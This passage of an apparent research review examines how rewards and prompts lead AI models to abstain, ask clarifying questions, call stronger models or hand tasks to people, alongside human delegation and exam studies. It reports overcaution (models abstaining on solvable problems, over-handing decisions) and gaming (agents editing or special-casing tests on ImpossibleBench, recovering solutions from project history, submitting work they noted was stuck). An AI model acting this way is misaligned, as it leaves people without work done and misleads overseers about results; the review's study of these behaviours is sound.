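The effect of penalizing false abstentions roughly matched the arithmetic. With no penalty, a model that can't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones earns an average of 0.3 points by always abstaining with a good explanation and 0.7*p* by always answering, where *p* is its chance of solving an answerable problem. It should therefore abstain whenever *p* is below 43%. This makes abstaining a safe way to avoid hard problems, and without the penalty false abstentions rose to 36.2%. With a penalty of 0.5, always abstaining loses 0.05 points on average, so it is no longer safe.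 Doubling the penalty changed little more.

Whether the final model seems to avoid problems depends on which model it is compared with. Liang and colleagues say that it preserves performance on answerable problems, and it does better than the model they started with. But the version trained without unanswerable problems almost never abstained and got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, about 10 points more than the final model. If the two versions do equally well on the problems both answer, the version that rarely abstained was right on about half of the problems that only it attempted. The final model therefore seems to abstain on a fair number of problems that a model of its size can learn to solve.

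The model apparently misclassifies some hard problems as incomplete, which differs somewhat from the avoidance that a safe score produces. On an answerable problem, "I don't know" scores worse than a wrong answer, so a model that classified the problem as answerable would gain nothing by abstaining. The person who receives the problem would notice little difference, though, and would look for missing information when none was missing.

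### Calls to a stronger model

*RelayLLM* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied help with the work itself, rather than with missing information. A small model solving mathematics problems can write a command that calls a larger model, its teacher, and sets how many tokens the teacher will generate. The teacher continues the solution for that long, and then the small model takes over again. Calls can range from a short one that resembles a hint to one for thousands of tokens, which comes close to handing the problem over to the teacher.

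Under their simple reward, a correct answer earns 1 point, and every response loses ρ, the share of its tokens that the teacher wrote. Their difficulty-aware reward also depends on how the other responses to the same problem turned out:

| Responses to the same problem | This response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| At least one succeeded without the teacher | Correct without a call | 1.5 |
| | Correct with a call | 1 − ρ |
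| | Wrong | 0 |
| Some succeeded, but only with the teacher | Correct with a call | 1 − ρ |
| | No call | −1 |
| None succeeded | Made a call | ρ |
| | No call | 0 |

The second case can penalize independent attempts that were worth making. If the small model has a 20% chance of solving a problem alone and four responses try, all four fail 41% of the time. Each of the four then loses a point if a response that called for help succeeded.

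In the third case, the model gets credit for asking even if it fails the task. A wrong response half written by the teacher earns 0.5 points. Even a tiny credit can have a large effect, because Huang and colleagues used GRPO with its usual normalization. If only one response in a group of eight wrong ones called for help, training reinforces that response as strongly for 0.01 points as for a full point. Huang and colleagues made such groups less common by training only on problems that the teacher solved at least half the time.

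They tested the approach mainly with Qwen3-1.7B as the small model and Qwen3-8B as the teacher. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no teacher | 44.1% | none |
| Simple reward | 49.3% | 0.43% |
| Difficulty-aware reward | 49.5% | 1.07% |
| Without the bonus for solving alone | 49.3% | 4.10% |
| Without the credit on unsolved problems | 47.6% | 0.65% |
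| Without removing problems too hard for the teacher | 48.8% | 3.30% |

When Huang and colleagues removed the bonus for solving alone, the model used almost four times as much of the teacher's output and was no more accurate, even though it lost points for every token of help. With the bonus, an unaided attempt with a 66% chance of success earns the same average reward as a call that takes 1% of the tokens and always succeeds. Without it, the unaided attempt would need a 99% chance. A small penalty for help may therefore not be enough to prevent needless calls.

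However, the credit for calls on unsolved problems seems to have been useful. Removing it lowered accuracy by 2 points, perhaps because the model had less reason to try the teacher on problems where help might eventually work. So rewarding calls for help regardless of the result isn't always harmful, at least when the model also gets a bonus for independence.

To see what the small model could do alone, Huang and colleagues blocked the command after training. The easier problems come from four of the benchmarks, and the harder ones come from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students:

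| Training | Easier, with teacher | Easier, without | Harder, with teacher | Harder, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | n/a | 59.5% | n/a | 13.2% |
| Simple reward | 66.0% | 61.1% | 15.8% | 13.1% |
| Difficulty-aware reward | 66.8% | 60.3% | 15.0% | 11.9% |

If the model had only learned to hand its work to the teacher, it should have done much worse alone than a model trained without a teacher. The model trained with the simple reward did slightly better alone on the easier problems and about the same on the harder ones. The model trained with the difficulty-aware reward, which led to more calls, did about 1 point worse on the harder problems. That gap could reflect some avoidance, but it is small enough to be chance.

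The blocked command may also have disrupted the model's writing. When Huang and colleagues replaced the teacher with models as small as 0.6 billion parameters, the 1.7-billion-parameter model still did better than with no teacher, though it is unlikely to have needed their expertise. Huang and colleagues think the model had become accustomed to outside help, so the test without a teacher probably understates what it could have done if it had never expected any.

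The call rate is the share of tokens that come from the teacher, so a rate of 1% can still mean frequent calls. If each solution is 1,000 tokens long, the small model could ask the teacher for ten tokens on every problem and still have a call rate of 1%. This hardly matters when the helper is another program, but it would matter to an engineer who had to read each half-finished solution before adding ten words.

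### Learning to do without the helper

In *EAPO* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the model consulted expert models less and less as training went on. The model had 7 billion parameters and worked on mathematics problems, and it could put questions to three copies of a 32-billion-parameter expert. The reward depended on the final answer, and a wrong answer in the correct format earned 0.1 points. The reward formula included no bonus or penalty for consulting an expert.

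Instead, Song and colleagues gradually withdrew the help. At training step *s*, each reply from an expert reached the model with probability 1/*s*, which is 10% at step 10 and 1% at step 100. They also reduced the number of turns the model could take.

Early in training, the model consulted the experts often and wrote shorter responses than a model trained alone. Song and colleagues attribute the shorter responses to the experts doing part of the reasoning, so the model did hand over work while help was plentiful and carried no penalty. Later, consultations fell sharply while accuracy remained stable, which they take as evidence that the model had absorbed the experts' skills. That may be partly right, but a model can also learn to stop asking because its questions almost never get an answer, even if it has learned nothing from the experts.

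The tests without experts are better evidence of skill. On three sets of competition problems, the model averaged 64.1 points out of 100, compared with 59.2 for a model trained without experts. A third model, which got replies 2% of the time throughout training, received about the same total help and averaged 59.7. So plentiful help at the start was useful, and it didn't leave the model unable to work alone. Huang and colleagues' small model always had access to its teacher in training, and it did several points worse without it. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say how much of the difference in results comes from withdrawing help during training.

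### A price for every question

When a model loses points for asking questions and earns nothing directly from them, the risk is instead that it asks too few. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, trained models to work out which object a shopper means. The shopper might ask the size of "that jacket" when several jackets are in view. The model can ask up to three clarifying questions, for example about brand, price or position, and a scripted user answers truthfully. The model earns 1 point for naming the right object, loses 1 point for naming a wrong one and loses 0.1 points for each question.

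With two candidates left, a guess is right half the time and earns 0 points on average. Asking a question that separates them raises the average to 0.9. With one candidate left, asking a question only loses the model 0.1 points. Asking therefore benefits the model only by improving its chance of success, which rules out the avoidance that can arise when asking itself earns credit.

Five reinforcement-learning runs with GRPO started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to imitate an ideal questioner. That starting model earned 0.938 points per request on the test set, and the five runs averaged 0.926. Most of the decline came from one run, in which the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 of 11,035 training requests. By the end, it asked only one question before answering 84% of the requests that needed more, and its average reward was 0.881. The other four runs ended close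 to where they started, so this failure is occasional.

Other results show milder signs of the same problem. The 48 hardest test requests either needed at least three questions or could not be resolved by any permitted set of questions. On these, the GRPO runs asked the ideal number of questions only 35% of the time, compared with 67% for the starting model. On a separate set of requests used during development, the averages are consistent with one run in five never asking about an ambiguous request.

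GRPO's normalization may be part of the explanation. Suppose that three of the four responses in a group ask a second question and then answer correctly, for 0.8 points each. The fourth asks one question and guesses between the last two candidates. A right guess earns 0.9 points and a wrong one −1.1, so guessing is worse on average. But after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the right guess scores +1.73 and the wrong one −1.73, so gaining 0.1 points by luck counts as much as losing 1.9. Since the two outcomes are equally likely, groups like this don't teach the model to ask the second question.

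Another weakness, according to Khebour and Krishnaswamy, is that this form of GRPO gives every turn in a dialogue the same score, so a useful question gets as much credit as a pointless one in the same dialogue. Their own method has the starting model write a question and an answer, and trains a small component only to choose between them. All five runs earned 0.940 or 0.941 points, barely more than the starting model. The component also received a list of the candidates still possible, an advantage over the other models, which had to work this out from the conversation.

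This experiment could have revealed needless questions, since 69% of the test requests needed none. The models trained with reinforcement learning asked practically no questions on those requests. But needless questions were easy to avoid here because each unambiguous request came with only one candidate, which showed that no question was needed. A coding agent isn't given a list of the possible meanings of a bug report.

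### Handing over a whole task to a person

The model could not earn its reward in any of these experiments by passing a whole task to a person. A limited search found no direct report of an agent that learned in training to hand over hard tasks. Customer-service environments would be a natural place to look, because some give the agent a tool for transferring the customer to a human. A transfer leaves the database unchanged, and scoring like τ-bench's would count that as the correct result for requests the agent should refuse.

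The lack of reports is weak evidence that the problem doesn't arise. Agents do find unintended routes to reward. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models trained on a mixture of agent tasks recovered finished solutions from a project's history or from leftover copies of its code. In one early run, models did this in 12% of all attempts at one set of coding tasks and in 43% of the attempts that earned a reward. But an agent can exploit credit for handing over a task only if the environment gives such credit, so a developer who rewards only working code would never see the behaviour.

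Existing methods are enough for a direct test. A developer could train a customer-service agent on a mixture of requests, some that it can handle and some that need a person, and vary the credit it gets for transferring the customer. The developer could then disable the transfer tool, as Huang and colleagues did with the teacher, and measure how many of the transferred requests the agent could have completed. A second agent, trained with no credit for transfers, would have to attempt the same requests for comparison, because the first might have lost skills it no longer practised.

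## Tests of finished models that are offered a way out

Researchers have also given finished models tasks that they could ask about, skip or hand over. These tests show how often a model uses one of these options and whether it does so on the right tasks. They can't show which reward caused the behaviour, because the prompt and the surrounding software also affect how often a model asks, and outsiders rarely know what rewards a developer used.

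### Handing over a prediction

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured handovers in eight models from four families. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, whether a hotel guest cancelled a booking, whether readers rated a comment as toxic and which of two films a viewer preferred.

Each case took two conversation turns. In the first, the model read the case and a statement of how reliable a simple rule was for similar cases, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700, and then made a prediction. In the second, it chose whether to act on that prediction or pass the decision to a person.

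The paper uses a version of Chow's rule. A correct action carries no penalty, a handover carries a penalty for the person's labour, and a wrong action carries a larger penalty than a handover. If the penalty for a mistake is four times the penalty for a handover, the model should hand over when its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/4, or 75%. The person is never wrong in this setup because the correct answer is defined as whatever people actually decided.

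The basic prompt mentions no costs, so the models had no stated threshold to follow. To find each model's implicit threshold, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to its handover rates at different levels of accuracy and took the accuracy at which the line crosses 50%. The last column of this table applies the cost rule in reverse, to show how costly a mistake would have to be for each threshold to be the right one:

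| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of a mistake, in handovers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no finite cost |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no finite cost |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted handover rate is still above 50% at perfect accuracy. It shouldn't be taken literally, because some models' handover rates rose and fell unevenly, so a straight line fits them poorly. Overall, though, all eight models handed over less as accuracy rose.

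Model size doesn't explain the differences. The larger Qwen model was 25 percentage points more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was 38 points less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A company that replaced one of these models with another could greatly change how many decisions reach its staff without intending to.

No threshold is wrong when the prompt doesn't say how bad a mistake is compared with a handover. But suppose a mistake is four times as bad. Acting on a prediction with a 90% chance of being right is then, on average, only 0.4 times as bad as handing it over, so handing it over is avoidance. By these estimates, four of the eight models would hand over such a prediction more than half the time. This wouldn't save them any work, because they had already made the prediction. The test therefore measures caution about mistakes, and a model that also had hours of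 work ahead of it might behave differently.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the statement about reliability, so each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. They inferred this estimate by comparing the model's new handover rate with its earlier ones. The average estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while the models' actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Mixtral was badly overconfident but still one of the two most cautious models, so confidence and caution can vary separately.

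GPT-5-mini seems well calibrated on average, with an inferred accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its inferred accuracy was as much as 38 points too low on some kinds of loan application and as much as 27 points too high on some kinds of comment. So it can hand over loan decisions it would get right and act on comment judgments it should hand over.

### Stating the cost of a mistake

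DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested whether models hand over more sensibly when the prompt states that a wrong action costs four times as much as a handover. The table gives the share of choices that matched the 75% threshold:

| Prompt and reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No stated cost, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
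| Stated cost and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both the cost and the reasoning to improve much. With reasoning alone, its predictions got better but it handed over too few of them. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, perhaps because its developer doesn't let users turn its reasoning off completely. The tests with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, against 250 for the others, but an improvement of 17 or 22 points is probably too large to be due to chance.

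Fine-tuning worked even better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost of a mistake, and compare the result with the cost of a handover. The trained model made the right choice in at least 98% of cases on every dataset, including the film preferences, which it hadn't seen in training.

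This result is less impressive because the prompt included a reliability figure, which an agent usually lacks. When the researchers removed that figure, the model made one up, typically between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. Its choices were right about 84% of the time overall, but only 48–68% of the time when a mistake was penalized as much as four handovers, which is when the exact accuracy matters most. Training had taught it to apply the break-even rule but not to estimate its chance of success, which an agent with a hard bug would have to do itself.

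### Skipping when a guess is free

In an informal experiment, one person gave ordinary chatbots 20 very difficult mathematics puzzles, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The chatbots could usually skip up to ten puzzles for 0 points each. Because a skip scored the same as a wrong answer, the break-even probability was 0%, and attempting every puzzle would give the highest expected score. Most of the chatbots skipped two or three puzzles, and the number changed with how many skips they were allowed. When they couldn't skip, they attempted all 20.

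The experimenter attributed the skipping to training on human ratings, which might teach models to avoid being wrong even when that works against their stated goal. A base version of Llama, without this training, skipped nothing. But it was the only base model in the experiment, and base models often don't follow instructions, so it may have ignored the option to skip.

The experimenter reported more than 40 runs but gave only rough numbers of skips and no results for each model. Another chatbot wrote the puzzles, which may not have had reliable answers. The models might also have assumed that a test with a skip option would penalize errors, as many exams do. Skipping also lost them very little, since a model with a 5% chance of solving each puzzle gives up only 0.15 points on average by skipping three. The experiment suggests that models may abstain even when the prompt offers no reward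 for it, but it is very weak evidence about why.

In better-documented tests of abstention, models have instead abstained too rarely. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models the penalties for wrong answers, and the models still answered far too many factual questions.

### An exit from impossible tasks

The strongest case for giving agents an exit comes from tasks that nobody can complete honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests of existing programming tasks to conflict with the written instructions. In the "conflicting" version, a test might require the same function call to return both 4 and 5. An agent can pass such tests only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognizes them and behaves differently, so its pass rate is its cheating rate.

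In the main experiment on real software projects, the prompt asked the agents to stop if they found flawed tests. But the software that ran the agents kept returning failed submissions for another try, so an agent that tried to stop had no clear way to end the task. Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task submit a short phrase that flagged it for a person and ended the run at once. On the conflicting tasks, this lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 had cheated on about half of these tasks, and its rate changed much less.

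An agent that uses the flag hands the task over, which is the right choice on these tasks however capable the agent is. Whether the option also leads to avoidance depends on how often agents flag solvable tasks. Zhong and colleagues describe the loss of performance on the original tasks as "relatively small", but they show it only in a chart.

Even a small drop in the success rate on solvable tasks can matter if impossible tasks are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 tasks are impossible. The flag would prevent about 2.3 cheats by GPT-5. If it also lowered the success rate on the other 95 tasks by 2.4 percentage points, the developer would lose about 2.3 honest solutions. The flag could still be worthwhile, because a person who receives a flagged task knows it is unfinished, whereas a cheat looks like a working patch.

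Some of the benchmark's tasks are faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 66 of the 348 conflicting software tasks because the changes had broken the test files, some of which would not compile. An agent that repaired such a file might count as cheating. These faults make the exact cheating rates less certain, but they don't explain why the rates fell so much when the flag became available.

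Cheating also depends on the wording of the prompt. On a set of shorter programming problems, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting tasks under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one, which asked it to stop and explain if any tests were flawed. For o3, the strict prompt lowered the rate from more than 85% to 33%. Clear permission to report a fault may therefore provide much of the benefit of a flag, at least for some models.

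Newer models still cheat on such tasks, but at very different rates. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found rates of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 2.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the shorter problems when the models had no tool for flagging.

In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave three 2026 models an explicit option to escalate to a person on seven of the conflicting software tasks. In the basic version, no model edited the forbidden tests in any of the 46 runs. When the prompt forbade editing the tests but didn't specify how to end the task, Claude Fable 5.1 escalated in all 13 runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash in four of eight and GPT-5.6 Sol in two of 12. Under the original benchmark's instruction to stop at flawed tests, none of them escalated in 13 runs. Fable, for example, stopped instead. So one sentence in the prompt could determine whether Fable escalated.

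These numbers are small, and the agents didn't have to discover that the tests contradicted each other, because this was in their prompt. Zhang also counted only edits to the tests, so an agent could have cheated in its own code without affecting the result.

An exit also helps when something in the environment blocks an otherwise solvable task. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, placed such obstacles in repair tasks. Agents without an escalation tool often kept trying after they had enough evidence that only outside help would work. With the tool, the share of runs that used up their whole budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%.

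The handovers were often poor, however. The agents reliably named the obstacle but often left out what they had already done and whether they had checked it. An engineer who received the invoice bug this way might learn that the test server was down but not that the agent had already ruled out two causes. The engineer would then waste time repeating that work, even if the handover was justified.

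Results like these have led to proposals to reward agents for stopping. According to *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), an OpenAI post-mortem lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among four patterns that contributed to misalignment. OpenAI proposes to reward agents in training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. Agents could use such a reward to avoid hard tasks unless the grader can tell a broken task from a hard one. ImpossibleBench's tasks are broken by design, so its results support giving agents an exit from broken tasks much more than they support rewarding agents for stopping when a task is merely hard.

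### Gaps that the agent has to notice

In HiL-Bench, the test of clarifying questions described earlier, success rates fell sharply when agents had to notice the gaps themselves. To see why, Trinh and colleagues measured how many of the gaps each model asked about and how many of its questions concerned a real gap:

| Model | Database: gaps found | Database: relevant questions | Software: gaps found | Software: relevant questions |
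|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The GPT models mostly asked too little. When they failed on database tasks, they had usually called the right tool with wrong values or reasoned from a wrong assumption, and having the question tool barely changed this. Claude did well on database tasks, but on software tasks it missed about two-thirds of the gaps while nearly three-quarters of its questions were irrelevant. It was asking too much and too little in the same set of tasks. (Some of those questions may have been sensible, since the benchmark counts any question that doesn't match a planned gap as irrelevant.)

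In 45% of the Claude failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. An agent can therefore recognize that it is likely to fail and still not ask.

The pass rates somewhat understate the agents' judgment. An agent must fill every gap to pass a task, so it can ask about most of what it needs and still fail most tasks. Suppose a database task has four gaps and an agent has an independent 61% chance of asking about each. It would ask about all four in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time. Claude's actual pass rate within three tries was 39%.

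When Trinh and colleagues let Claude read the database tasks but not explore the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. Most of the gaps become visible only after some work, so an agent that asks all its questions at the start would miss them. This is another reason not to reward early questions more than later ones.

The newest models do much better. On 5 December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard listed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77%, GPT-6 Astra at 65% and Gemini 4 Argon at 62%. The scores appear to be the share of tasks solved within three tries. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38% on this leaderboard but 24% in the original paper, so the setup has probably changed and the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Within the leaderboard, though, Claude Fable 5.2 scores about twice as high as Claude Opus 4.6.

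The early results therefore don't show that leading models still ask far too little. The improvement has several possible causes. Developers may have trained models to ask, since Trinh and colleagues showed that this works, and 200 of the 300 tasks are public. The leaderboard scores also don't include the number of questions, so a model could have improved partly by asking more questions, whether or not they were needed. The benchmark has no complete tasks on which to count needless questions.

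### The effect of the surrounding software

*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding products instead of the original test software. The products included Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both have built-in tools for asking the user questions, but the agents seldom used them. In some cases, the product strongly discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had started writing code.

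The researchers then gave the agents another question tool and rewrote their instructions. The best version for Codex included warnings that it would fail if it didn't ask and a ban on inferring missing requirements from existing code. Codex's average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7, and its success rate within three tries rose from 7% to 53%. Claude Code's success rate rose only from 3% to 15%. It responded less to the warnings and more to the ban on inferring requirements.

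Codex asked more than nine times as many questions with no further training, so it is risky to infer anything about a model's training rewards from how often it asks in a product. A developer could also easily overcorrect. About five questions suit a task with three to five gaps, but the same instructions might produce several needless questions on a task with no gaps.

### When doing nothing counts as success

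A test can also give a good score to an agent that hands over too much, which hides the problem. The clearest example is the do-nothing agent described earlier, which passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks because the correct outcome in those tasks was to leave the database unchanged.

An agent that transferred every airline customer to a person would get the same score. If a new model did better on these tasks by transferring customers sooner, a developer might think it knew the rules better, although staff would receive more calls.

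An agent that transfers every request would be a useful baseline for any test with an exit, and it takes almost no effort to run. The test should also report results separately for requests that the agent can complete and requests that it should refuse. An agent that transfers too many requests would then do badly on the first group, whatever it scores on the second.

### Too much and too little

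The results seem to conflict. Several models in *Act or Escalate?* handed over decisions they would probably have got right, while most of the early models in HiL-Bench guessed when they should have asked. This is partly because the researchers tested different models, but the tests also differ in how much help they give the model.

The prompt in *Act or Escalate?* gives the model its chance of being right and offers only two actions, one of which is to hand over. In HiL-Bench, the agent has to notice that something is missing, realize that it can't find the answer itself and think of asking, all while working on the task. Models seem to hand over readily when they are told about the doubt and the option to hand over, and much less readily when they have to find the doubt themselves. Fable's behaviour fits this, since it escalated every time under a prompt that described the contradiction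 and left the ending open.

GPT-5's use of the flag in ImpossibleBench is a partial exception, because GPT-5 had to find the contradictions itself. But failing tests gave it repeated evidence that something was wrong. A missing requirement often produces no error message, so an agent can finish the wrong task without any sign of trouble.

This makes it hard to correct a model with a single credit for asking. A larger credit might have helped GPT-5.4 on incomplete database tasks, but it would have hurt a model like Llama 3.3 70B, which already hands over more than it should under most plausible costs. The same credit could improve GPT-5-mini's judgments about comments but also make it hand over even more loan decisions that it would get right. Claude Opus 4.6 had both problems on software tasks, where it needed to ask better questions more than it needed to ask more or fewer.

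## Studies of people who hand decisions over and people who receive them

Exam designers have long made leaving a question blank safer than getting it wrong, usually to discourage guessing. This gives students a choice like the one in the abstention experiments. A blank is an abstention because nobody else takes over the question. Unlike most of the training experiments, some exam studies can show how students would have scored on the questions they skipped.

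### Exams that make blank answers safe

Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2019), in *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, analysed 9,906 tests from a mathematics contest for school students in Madrid. Each test had 25 questions with five possible answers. A correct answer earned 5 points and a wrong one earned 0. A blank earned 0 on the first 13 questions and 1 point on the last 12. On average, students left blank 5% of the first 13 questions and 40% of the last 12.

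The break-even probability in the second part was 20%, the same as the chance of guessing correctly among five answers. So on average, students gained nothing by leaving a question blank, and they lost points by doing so whenever they could rule out even one wrong answer.

When the students skipped more questions, they don't seem to have picked out the ones they would have got wrong. They were right on 46% of the questions they attempted in the first part and 48% in the second. Selective skipping should have raised the second figure much more. Iriberri and Rey-Biel had asked the organizers to keep the two parts equally difficult. If they were, the students would have got about 40% of the extra blanks right, twice the break-even probability. This estimate could be too high, because the part that rewarded blanks always came second, when the questions may have been harder or time may have been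 short.

*The effect of a 'don't know' option on test scores* (1999) reports a more direct measurement, from medical students at Maastricht University. The students marked each statement true, false or "don't know", then went back and replaced every "don't know" with true or false. They got about 55% of the statements they had first skipped right, beating chance by 4.5 and 5.9 percentage points in the two tests. Each wrong answer cancelled a correct one, so answering raised the expected score whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. Answering every statement would therefore have raised the students' scores slightly, by 2.5 and 3.4 percentage points. Most of their correct answers on the skipped statements were lucky guesses, though, so they knew much less about those statements than the 55% might suggest.

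Dutch medical schools later replaced a test that had a "don't know" option with one that didn't. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) compared the results of 5,914 students on both tests. Among students with the same score on the old test, those who had left more questions blank generally did better on the new one. For first-year students, each additional standard deviation of blanks was associated with a score 0.47 standard deviations higher on the new test. By the fifth year this had fallen to 0.22, and for some fifth-year students the relationship was reversed. Cautious students, especially new ones, probably had partial knowledge that the old test didn't reward them for using.

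Students' caution can distort their test scores. *The don't know option in progress testing* attributes 27% of the variation in scores among students at the same stage to knowledge and another 8% to how readily they chose "don't know".

Some of this caution is probably risk aversion. In the Madrid contest, girls left an average of 5.4 questions blank in the second part and boys left 4.5, and Iriberri and Rey-Biel conclude that risk aversion explains most of the difference in how girls and boys responded to the reward. However, they measured risk aversion by asking students how sure they had to be before answering when a blank earned a point. That is close to asking how many questions they left blank, so the result is weak evidence about the cause.

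According to *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules*, penalizing errors and rewarding abstentions are equivalent only for test-takers who don't mind risk. Standard reinforcement learning improves the average reward without penalizing risk, so the equivalence holds for a trained model. It also holds under GRPO's normalization, because adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change the normalized scores.

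### Passing a decision on to avoid blame

People who hand a decision to someone else may also escape blame for it. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured this with university students in Zurich, who played a game in groups of four. Player A could choose between two ways of dividing 20 points or pass the choice to player B, who then had to make it. The fair division gave everyone 5 points, and the unfair one gave A and B 9 each and the other two players 1 each. Once the division was chosen, one of those other two players could spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

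When A chose the unfair division, this player took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A delegated and B chose it, A lost 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. A could have guaranteed a fair result, yet B received about three-quarters of their combined punishment.

In groups where punishment was possible, 56% of the A players delegated, compared with 17% in groups where it wasn't. Only about 35 players made the choice in each version, but the difference is large. The game removed the usual reasons to delegate, since B had no better information than A and the choice took no skill or effort.

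Delegating to a machine protected A less. In another version, A could leave the choice to a computerized die, which picked the unfair division 40% of the time. When it did, A lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when A chose the unfair division directly.

*Passing the Buck* (2016), by Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham, studied more ordinary decisions. In one experiment, described in Northeastern University's *New research explores why people 'pass the buck'*, participants imagined booking a business-trip hotel for themselves or their boss, and could leave the choice to an office manager. They delegated more often when the room was for the boss, especially when the options were poor two-star hotels. Across several kinds of decision, people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when it affected someone else rather than only themselves.

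Fear of blame was only part of the reason. Participants delegated more when the boss would know who had made the booking, but even when the boss wouldn't, they delegated more than for their own trips. Steffel attributes this to people's dislike of feeling responsible for someone else's bad outcome. The university's account gives no sample sizes, and the hotel bookings were imaginary, so the exact ratios may not apply to real workplaces.

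Steffel and Williams's *Delegating Decisions*, which covers eight experiments on choices people might regret, reports that participants handed over difficult decisions whether or not the other person had any expertise. They delegated less if they would still be officially responsible for the result, according to the World Economic Forum's *With great power, comes great responsibility* (2016), an article about the same research.

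### What carries over to a trained model

A model can learn the same pattern without fearing blame or regret if handing over scored better than trying during its training. Delegating was also the most profitable choice in Bartling and Fischbacher's game when punishment was possible. It earned A an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair division and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

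In a version with ten rounds and new groups each time, A players delegated in 53% of the first five rounds and 66% of the last five. The punishment for delegating didn't change over the rounds, so Bartling and Fischbacher think the players were learning what paid. This result is the human evidence closest to reinforcement learning.

Two findings on delegation also correspond to choices a developer makes. A person who delegates without considering the other person's expertise behaves like an agent that gets a fixed credit for asking. A person who delegates less because they remain officially responsible is more like a model trained with learning to defer, which loses points for the expert's mistakes.

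The motives and effect sizes in these studies don't carry over from people to AI models. If a model hands over more decisions than it should under the break-even rule, the cause is more likely to be something in its training, such as one gate shared by easy and hard tasks, than a dislike of responsibility. Assuring the model that nobody will blame it won't remove the habit unless the developer also changes the rewards.

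### How the mixture of handovers changes the person's accuracy

Many methods for learning to defer assume that a person's accuracy doesn't depend on which cases the model passes to them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption.

The researchers first checked which cases models send to people. In a set of chest X-rays, the rarer of two diagnoses made up about 3% of the training images. Three standard methods, each set to defer about 10% of all cases, deferred between 38% and 48% of the cases with that diagnosis. A model is trained on few examples of a rare class and is less confident about them, so the mix of cases a person receives is very different from the mix the model receives.

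Pesenti and colleagues then recruited 300 people online to sort images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, and kept the 226 who had stayed on the task. Each person sorted 150 images that a model had deferred. The share of smooth galaxies was 50% for one group, 90% for another and 10% for the third. All the images came from the same two pools, so the groups differed in the proportion of smooth galaxies but not in how hard each kind of image was.

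People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy they saw most. They sorted 79% of the smooth galaxies correctly when these were rare, 72% when they were half of the images and 62% when they were common. Over all 150 images, accuracy was 75% with the even mixture and 65% and 66% with the two skewed mixtures.

The mixture alone had no significant effect (p = 0.735), but the mixture in combination with the kind of galaxy did. This is consistent with the drop of ten points. With mostly smooth galaxies, people got 62% of the smooth ones and 86% of the others right, which averages 74% if both kinds count equally, almost the same as with the even mixture. But nine in ten of their images were smooth galaxies, which they did worse on, so they made about ten more mistakes per 100 images than with the even mixture.

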